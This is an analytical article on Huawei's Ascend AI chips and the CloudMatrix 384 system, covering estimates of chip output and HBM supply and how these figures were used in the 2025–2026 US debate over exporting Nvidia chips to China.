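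SemiAnalysis made a more serious allegation, that HBM kept reaching China after the ban. The controls covered HBM sold by itself, but still allowed sales of finished chips containing HBM if the chips were not too powerful. SemiAnalysis alleged that CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's HBM distributor in Greater China, was supplying memory to Faraday, a chip-design company, and that Faraday shipped it to China inside nominal chip packages so that buyers could take the memory out. The main public evidence was a sharp rise in CoAsia's revenue in 2025, just after the controls took effect.

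That is suggestive, but a distributor's revenue can rise for other reasons. In September, SemiAnalysis reported that revenue had returned to normal and said it believed its own disclosures had stopped the trade. The public parts of the two articles contain no response from CoAsia or Faraday. Epoch AI later made what it called a "highly speculative" estimate of how much memory might have moved this way. It treated revenue above the usual level as smuggled HBM, at an assumed $15 a gigabyte.

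### What TechInsights found inside the 910C

The 2024 teardown was of a 910B, but the CloudMatrix uses the 910C. SemiAnalysis claimed in April that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained both chips and that "every single one used TSMC dies". TechInsights (2025) didn't publicly confirm that it had a 910C until late August, when it released its first analyses to subscribers.

In findings released in October, TechInsights concluded from multiple samples of the 910C that TSMC had made the compute dies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The samples also contained older-generation memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. SemiAnalysis was therefore right that the 910C was at least partly made in foreign factories.

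A teardown can identify who made a chip's die, but not how many more of those dies Huawei has, when it bought them or which companies handled them on the way. A few samples also can't establish that all 910Cs are alike, and SemiAnalysis's own count for 2025 includes chips with dies from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

According to Notebookcheck, TSMC responded that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a newer one, and that TSMC had since halted production and sales. If so, Huawei was using old stock, as SemiAnalysis had said, and the teardown doesn't support the rumour of a continuing supply.

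### Could China replace the imports?

SemiAnalysis thought SMIC would soon be able to supply the dies. It estimated SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. SMIC used only a small part of that capacity for Ascend dies, because smaller phone chips were better business. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory to match SMIC's dies.

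SMIC's difficulty is yield, the share of dies that work. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so a large die is much more likely to contain one. Epoch AI illustrates this with a phone chip of 137 square millimetres and a 70% yield. At the same defect rate, about 18% of 665-square-millimetre dies, the size used in the 910C, would work, compared with about 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies. More of the smaller dies would also fit on each wafer. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, and Epoch AI thinks yield is probably why Huawei made them smaller.

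SemiAnalysis called HBM the bottleneck because the expected supply would support far fewer 910Cs than the five million that SMIC's dies could have supported. CXMT, China's main maker of memory chips, had shipped very little HBM, and SemiAnalysis expected the company to make only about two million stacks in 2026. At eight stacks per 910C, that is enough for 250,000, and SemiAnalysis gave a range of 250,000 to 300,000.

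### From chips to systems

Estimates of how many Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025 differ by a factor of four. A US official put the figure at 200,000. Patel and colleagues called that number "significantly off the mark" and estimated 805,000, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. That total was up from 507,000 in 2024, mostly 910Bs. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000 for 2025, but it relied on SemiAnalysis for some of its inputs, so the two estimates aren't fully independent.

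Dividing by 384 gives the largest number of CloudMatrix systems that each estimate would allow.

| Estimate | Ascend 910Cs | CloudMatrix 384s, at most |
|---|---|---|
| US official, output in 2025 (all Ascend chips) | 200,000 | 520 |
| SemiAnalysis, output in 2025 | 653,000 | 1,700 |
| SemiAnalysis, forecast for 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | 650–780 |
| Epoch AI, estimate for 2026 | 430,000 | 1,120 |
| SemiAnalysis, limit set by TSMC dies | 1,050,000 | 2,730 |
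| SemiAnalysis, limit set by HBM stockpile | 1,600,000 | 4,170 |

These are upper limits, because they assume that Huawei puts every 910C into a CloudMatrix and keeps no spares. On SemiAnalysis's figures for peak computing power, 1,700 CloudMatrix systems equal about 2,800 of Nvidia's racks, which would contain roughly 200,000 Blackwell GPUs. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips of all kinds in 2025.

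### Why the 2026 forecast was too low

In September 2025, SemiAnalysis predicted that Huawei would not be able to make one million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. A year later, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM memory | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Old stockpile, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 339,000 |
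| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

An H100-equivalent is a chip's peak computing power divided by that of an Nvidia H100. The unit counts come from Epoch AI, and the last column is calculated with its conversion method, which counts a 910C as 0.79 of an H100 and an Ascend 950 as about 0.51.

SemiAnalysis's forecast for Chinese HBM has held up quite well. It expected enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, and Epoch AI's figure is 240,000. If anything, the forecast was too optimistic, since the 950DT needs only half as many stacks as the 910C. SemiAnalysis's forecast of Huawei's total chip output was wrong mainly because Huawei found a way to build half its chips without HBM.

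SemiAnalysis had dismissed that option, arguing that slower kinds of memory were unsuitable for leading language models, whether for large-scale use or for modern reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. The objection had some merit. The 950PR has only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, which would make it a poor chip for decode, so Huawei designed it for prefill, which depends less on bandwidth. Epoch AI infers the type of memory from the low bandwidth and from a purported photograph, in which the memory modules sit too far from the compute dies to be HBM.

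The two firms also disagree about how much of the stockpile was left. SemiAnalysis expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that Huawei entered 2026 with enough for 280,000 910C chips. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 by assuming that some of the 2025 chips used smuggled memory, which left more of the stockpile unused. The result depends heavily on how many chips had already been made. Epoch AI subtracts the memory in about 910,000 chips made in late 2024 and 2025. Subtracting all 1.3 million that SemiAnalysis counted for the two years, with the same packaging losses, would leave enough for fewer than 60,000.

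Epoch AI's total is also an estimate. It matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units, but its largest component, the 750,000 950PRs, comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. The match may therefore be better evidence of what Huawei planned to make than of what it has made.

Counting chips also makes Huawei's growth look faster than it is. The number of chips nearly doubles from 2025 to 2026, but an Ascend 950 has less peak computing power than a 910C by Epoch AI's measure. If a 910B counts as half a 910C, total computing power rises by roughly 50%, from about 575,000 H100-equivalents based on SemiAnalysis's 2025 figures to 880,000 for 2026.

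### Huawei's share of the total

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's total, equal to 880,000 H100s, is less than 4% of that, and at most 6% within Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. The comparison uses peak performance, so it doesn't account for Huawei's less mature software, which would lower its share, or any benefit from linking more chips together, which would raise it.

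The outlook is worse for Huawei if it has to rely on HBM made in China. Epoch AI estimates that its output would then reach about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's. Huawei would do better on total memory bandwidth, at 3.2%. Smuggling could add to this, but even ten times as much smuggled HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers would leave it at about 11% of Nvidia's computing output, and would cost more than $40 billion.

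More Chinese HBM won't close the gap with Nvidia by itself either. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. But it also expects Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from 2.7 times Huawei's to nine times over the same two years. The weakness of Huawei's individual chips, which the CloudMatrix was designed to work around, would then be almost as large a handicap as the memory shortage.

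## How the claim was used in the export-control debate

In mid-April 2025, within days of SemiAnalysis publishing its comparison, the US government began to require licences for selling Nvidia's H20 in China. Nvidia had designed the H20, a slowed-down chip, to comply with earlier export rules. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion from the blocked sales, and in early May Huang complained that American companies were losing a market that would probably be worth $50 billion within two or three years (Fortune, 2025). The quality of Huawei's machines now mattered to anyone deciding what Nvidia could sell. Over the next year, people cited the CloudMatrix in arguments for both tighter and looser controls.

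### SemiAnalysis and the loopholes

In their April post, Patel and colleagues argued for tighter controls. They said Huawei had built a competitive machine largely from foreign parts, so the US government could still slow it down by cutting off foreign supplies of HBM, chipmaking tools, servicing for those tools, and chemicals such as photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits. They also pointed to front companies, since Huawei had obtained its TSMC dies through Sophgo.

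In September, Patel and colleagues wrote that Japan and the Netherlands often match American equipment controls six months late or not at all, which gives Chinese factories time to order years' worth of tools. They wanted allies to act together and to control re-exports through other countries. They also wanted the Commerce Department to add the memory maker CXMT to its Entity List, the restricted trade list that already included Huawei. They thought listing CXMT alone would not be enough, because other Chinese firms could do the stacking and packaging for it.

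The Commerce Department had already warned companies in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips, including the 910C, could break US export rules, because the chips were probably designed or made in violation of those rules. The warning was based on the chips' origin and applied regardless of their speed.

### Huang's opposite conclusion

Huang used the same machine to argue against the controls. In a television interview on 28 May, reported in Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Warns That Chinese AI Rivals Are Now 'Formidable'* (2025), he said Chinese companies were filling the gap left by American ones. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO says Huawei's new CloudMatrix AI cluster competes with Grace Blackwell*, he called Huawei's technology "probably comparable to an H200" and said CloudMatrix "scales up to even a larger system" than Grace Blackwell, the family that includes the GB200 NVL72. A week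 earlier, in Taipei, he had called the export controls "a failure".

Huang's remark about size was accurate, but size doesn't show how fast either system is. His comparison with the H200 was generous, since the 910C has about 79% of that chip's peak computing power and two-thirds of its memory bandwidth. Huang knew the market well, but he also had an obvious reason to praise Huawei, because making it look strong weakened the case for restricting Nvidia's sales to China.

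By October, Jensen Huang was saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero and that he couldn't imagine any policymaker thinking that was a good idea (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*).

### The H20 and H200 decisions

The government reversed itself on the H20 in the summer of 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that China had required Nvidia's sales to resume before it would ship rare-earth materials again, according to Patel and colleagues. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, gave a reason closer to Huang's: Nvidia's absence would leave Huawei with the whole Chinese market and the means to expand abroad.

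On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) reported that he had concluded the sales carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. Officials had considered the performance of the CloudMatrix 384 and how many chips Huawei was likely to make. Their options ranged from exporting no AI chips to exporting everything to overwhelm Huawei in its home market.

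Bloomberg's source was one unnamed person familiar with the deliberations, who may have described the reasoning correctly, but there were other possible motives. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, notes that the change followed a summit between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang. There also seems to be no public evidence that SemiAnalysis's article influenced the decision. By December, officials could have got the CloudMatrix's specifications from Huawei's paper.

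### Performance or volume?

The argument for selling, so far as it rests on the CloudMatrix, goes roughly like this:

1. Huawei already offers systems that perform about as well as those Chinese companies could build with H200s.
2. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia can therefore buy the same capability from Huawei.
3. Refusing to sell costs Nvidia revenue and gives Huawei customers.
4. So refusing to sell costs the United States a lot and gains it little.

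The performance claim is quite strong. In tests with DeepSeek-R1, the CloudMatrix performed comparably to the GB200 NVL72, whose GPUs are a generation newer than the H200. Huawei's software is less mature and its system uses more power, but a Chinese buyer who could get a CloudMatrix would still have a reasonably good system.

The trouble is in the second step, because it assumes that Huawei has enough systems to sell. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued that it does not. In CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, he wrote that Huawei's annual output of computing power was a small fraction of Nvidia's and that the gap was widening. His argument can be set out as follows:

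1. What a country can do with AI depends on its total computing power, because developers can combine many weaker chips into a world-class data centre.
2. Huawei can add only a small amount of computing power each year.
3. Nvidia's chips would add to that amount, not replace it.
4. So controls on chips still limit China, however good one Huawei system may be.

McGuire also said that the H200 was better than any chip Huawei planned to make for at least two years. This comparison doesn't rebut Huang's argument, because Huawei designed the CloudMatrix to make up for weak individual chips. The machine is also good evidence for McGuire's own premise that weaker chips can provide substantial computing power when combined.

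His numbers on volume are more persuasive. He thought Nvidia might export three million H200s to China in 2026, which would at least triple the computing power China could add domestically that year. Epoch AI's later estimates support this, because three million H200s would have about 3.4 times the peak computing power of all the Ascend chips it expects Huawei to make in 2026.

McGuire's conclusion would hold even with a large error about performance. If each of the 653,000 910Cs in SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2025 had matched a Blackwell GPU, Huawei would still have made only about 15% as many chips as Nvidia sold that year. An error about volume would matter much more. If Huawei could make five million 910Cs a year, which SemiAnalysis thought possible with unlimited memory, those chips would have more computing power than McGuire's three million H200s, and the case for withholding the H200s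 would be weak.

Officials reportedly considered Huawei's likely output, which affects whether approving the sales was reasonable. An official who expected millions of 910Cs in 2026 could reasonably have approved them, but SemiAnalysis forecast 250,000 to 300,000, which would be too few to replace the chips Nvidia was withholding.

The memory shortage also weakens the third step in the argument for selling. If Huawei can already sell every chip it can make, turning Nvidia away doesn't give Huawei many extra sales, at least for now. Nvidia also loses less than the size of the Chinese market suggests. When it stopped selling the H200 in China in November 2026, its acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said a backlog of orders for newer chips would protect its overall revenue, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

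Sacks's argument holds up better because it doesn't require Huawei to match Nvidia. If Chinese programmers keep working with Nvidia's software, Huawei gets less of the feedback it needs to improve its own. That effect could build over years even if Huawei's factories are at capacity today. But it depends on the Chinese government letting companies buy Nvidia's chips, which the US government can't arrange.

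Other critics of the H200 decision didn't rely on the CloudMatrix. Michael Horowitz, also at CFR, said that the chips would help China's military and that China might reject them and hold out for Blackwell. His colleague Zongyuan Zoe Liu argued that backing down had taught Chinese leaders to take future controls less seriously.

### "Export controls are working"

In September 2025, five months after writing about loopholes, Patel and colleagues declared that "Export controls are working". The April post explained how Huawei had got its existing stock of dies and memory because the controls failed to stop it. The September article estimated how many chips Huawei could make once that stock ran out, and forecast a sharp fall for lack of HBM. The two claims are compatible because controls that fail to prevent a buyer from building a stockpile can still prevent it from replacing what it uses.

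The article gave some good evidence that the shortage was real. In trade talks, Chinese officials had asked the US to relax its controls on HBM, but had not asked for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers. This suggests that the officials also saw memory as the main constraint. Patel and colleagues also cited DeepSeek's difficulties with Ascend chips, but this is weaker evidence because poor software could explain those difficulties as easily as a lack of chips.

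The forecast turned out too pessimistic about Huawei, so "working" was too strong if it meant that Huawei's output would shrink. The word still looks right if it meant that Huawei would stay far behind Nvidia in total computing power.

SemiAnalysis accepted sales of the H20, but wanted the US to allow better chips only once China could ship a rival to the H20E, a version with more memory, "in significant volumes". This rule at least covers both performance and volume, but it is hard to apply. The article said the H20 and the 910C were arguably comparable, and Huawei was already making the 910C in large numbers, so a supporter of H200 sales could have said that Huawei had already met the condition. Patel and colleagues would presumably have replied that those chips used up foreign parts that Huawei couldn't replace.

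### China turns the chips away

Chinese officials had already discouraged companies from buying the H20, although most people in the American debate assumed that China would buy whatever Nvidia could sell. SemiAnalysis thought the officials would relent as soon as Huawei ran out of HBM, or that they might be bluffing to get a better chip.

The US government opened individual licensing for the H200 in January 2026 and approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The chips had to pass through the United States, where they incurred a 25% tariff. The first ones reached China only in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia was still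 forecasting no data-centre revenue from China that month, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026).

Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each. But AsiaOne reported that about 600,000 more were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Those chips have about as much peak computing power as 2,000 CloudMatrix systems, or about two-thirds of what Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire 2026 output.

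Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told reporters that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. SemiAnalysis seems to have been right that Chinese companies wanted the hardware but wrong, so far, about how long their government would resist. That resistance also weakens both sides' predictions about the H200, since Nvidia didn't get the chance to overwhelm Huawei and China didn't get the three million chips that worried McGuire.

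Huang kept arguing for access to the Chinese market. In April 2026 he told podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding it was "a disservice to our country", but in May he said that Nvidia had "largely conceded" it to Huawei. He resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed. US authorities were investigating the Singapore company over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Days later, Kress announced that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed H200s to China. She didn't say why or whether the halt was permanent, so the licensing policy may remain in place with nobody using it.

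### The rules in December 2026

By then the US government was focusing on chips outside China. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Four GB200 NVL72 racks come just under the limit. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

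BIS (2026) said the rule should stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computers in third countries. SemiAnalysis had been less concerned about renting. It noted that ByteDance used Blackwell GPUs from American cloud companies, and argued that inspectors could check chips more easily in Malaysia than in China. It also argued that the US could cut off access later, as the new rule now does.

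Rented chips are also relevant to the claim that Huawei is an adequate substitute. Technopolis News reported that every leading Chinese model showed signs of training on Grace Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres abroad. If so, Chinese labs were going to considerable trouble to use Nvidia's systems for their most demanding work, even though Huawei had a system that looked comparable on paper.

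The November rule also addresses the Sophgo problem through stricter checks on chip factories. Congress may go further. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes Senate bills that would let Congress review chip licences, track exported chips and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American equipment controls. Getting allies to match those controls was one of SemiAnalysis's main requests.

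The ban on selling HBM by itself to China remains. The data-centre rule excludes HBM only because a separate category covers it. American pressure on CXMT has also increased. *CXMT's global DRAM push runs into US curbs* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that the company had sued the Pentagon over its designation as a Chinese military company. That designation is separate from the Entity List. *Senator Cotton fordert US-Verbot für Chinas Speicherhersteller CXMT* (Seyfferth, 2026) reported that Senator Tom Cotton called in November for banning CXMT from the American market.

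CXMT has meanwhile made some progress. By August it was producing small quantities of HBM3E, a fairly recent generation of the memory, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Popa (2026), citing Reuters in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, reported that in October the company planned to start regular production within two months, although only 20% to 30% of its chips worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix.

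In late November, Downing (2026) wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume, but that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. If a Chinese factory is making it, controls on CXMT and its equipment suppliers will matter more and the ban on foreign HBM will gradually matter less. If Huawei is using old stock or smuggled memory, better enforcement of the existing ban could still do a lot to limit how many systems it can build.
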